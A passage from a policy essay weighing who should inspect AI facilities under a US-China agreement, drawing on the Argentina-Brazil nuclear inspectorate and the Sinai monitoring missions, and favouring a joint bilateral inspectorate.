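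An international agency would be easier to defend as impartial, and would be more useful if many countries joined. Chennery and colleagues found that international agencies ran only about a fifth of the mechanisms in their data but carried out 9 of the 13 checks that followed a challenge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new agency for a worldwide AI treaty, partly because its findings would be harder to dismiss as political, but they leave aside whether such a treaty is achievable. The United States and China could run the agency jointly, but it could then do little when they disagreed. Otherwise, each would worry about what the agency might learn.

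Argentina and Brazil offer a model in between. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect their nuclear sites, with 50 inspectors, half from each country. Pregenzer and colleagues report that it had made 56 inspections by the end of 1993. An international agency then joined the arrangement as a further check. People from both countries would have backed every finding, which would be valuable in a dispute between Washington and Beijing. But Argentina and Brazil had been cooperating on civilian nuclear power since 1980, and did not begin to open their sensitive plants to each other until 1987. They had also decided that they no longer wanted the bomb, whereas the United States and China both still want the most advanced AI.

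A joint inspectorate nonetheless looks like the best choice for a first agreement between the United States and China. Americans and Chinese would inspect together, each side would use its own trusted computers, and a third country could provide the building where they compared results. The inspectorate could borrow some useful rules from the MFO, whose director both parties approve. Either party can refuse personnel of a particular nationality, and both pay. The inspectorate would be closer to the MFO than to the American mission of 1976, which drew its authority from the United States, a country both sides were anxious to please.

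Inspectors from other countries could join later. Vannoni thinks that Israel wanted more than one outside monitor in 1975 because a patron can change its policy suddenly, as the Soviet Union's break with Egypt had shown. The same risk is a reason to use inspectors from several countries at AI facilities. But in 1977 Egypt and Israel both refused to let citizens of third countries do even support jobs at the American camp. Five years later, when a peace treaty was in force and they had the right to reject any contingent, they accepted soldiers from about ten other countries.
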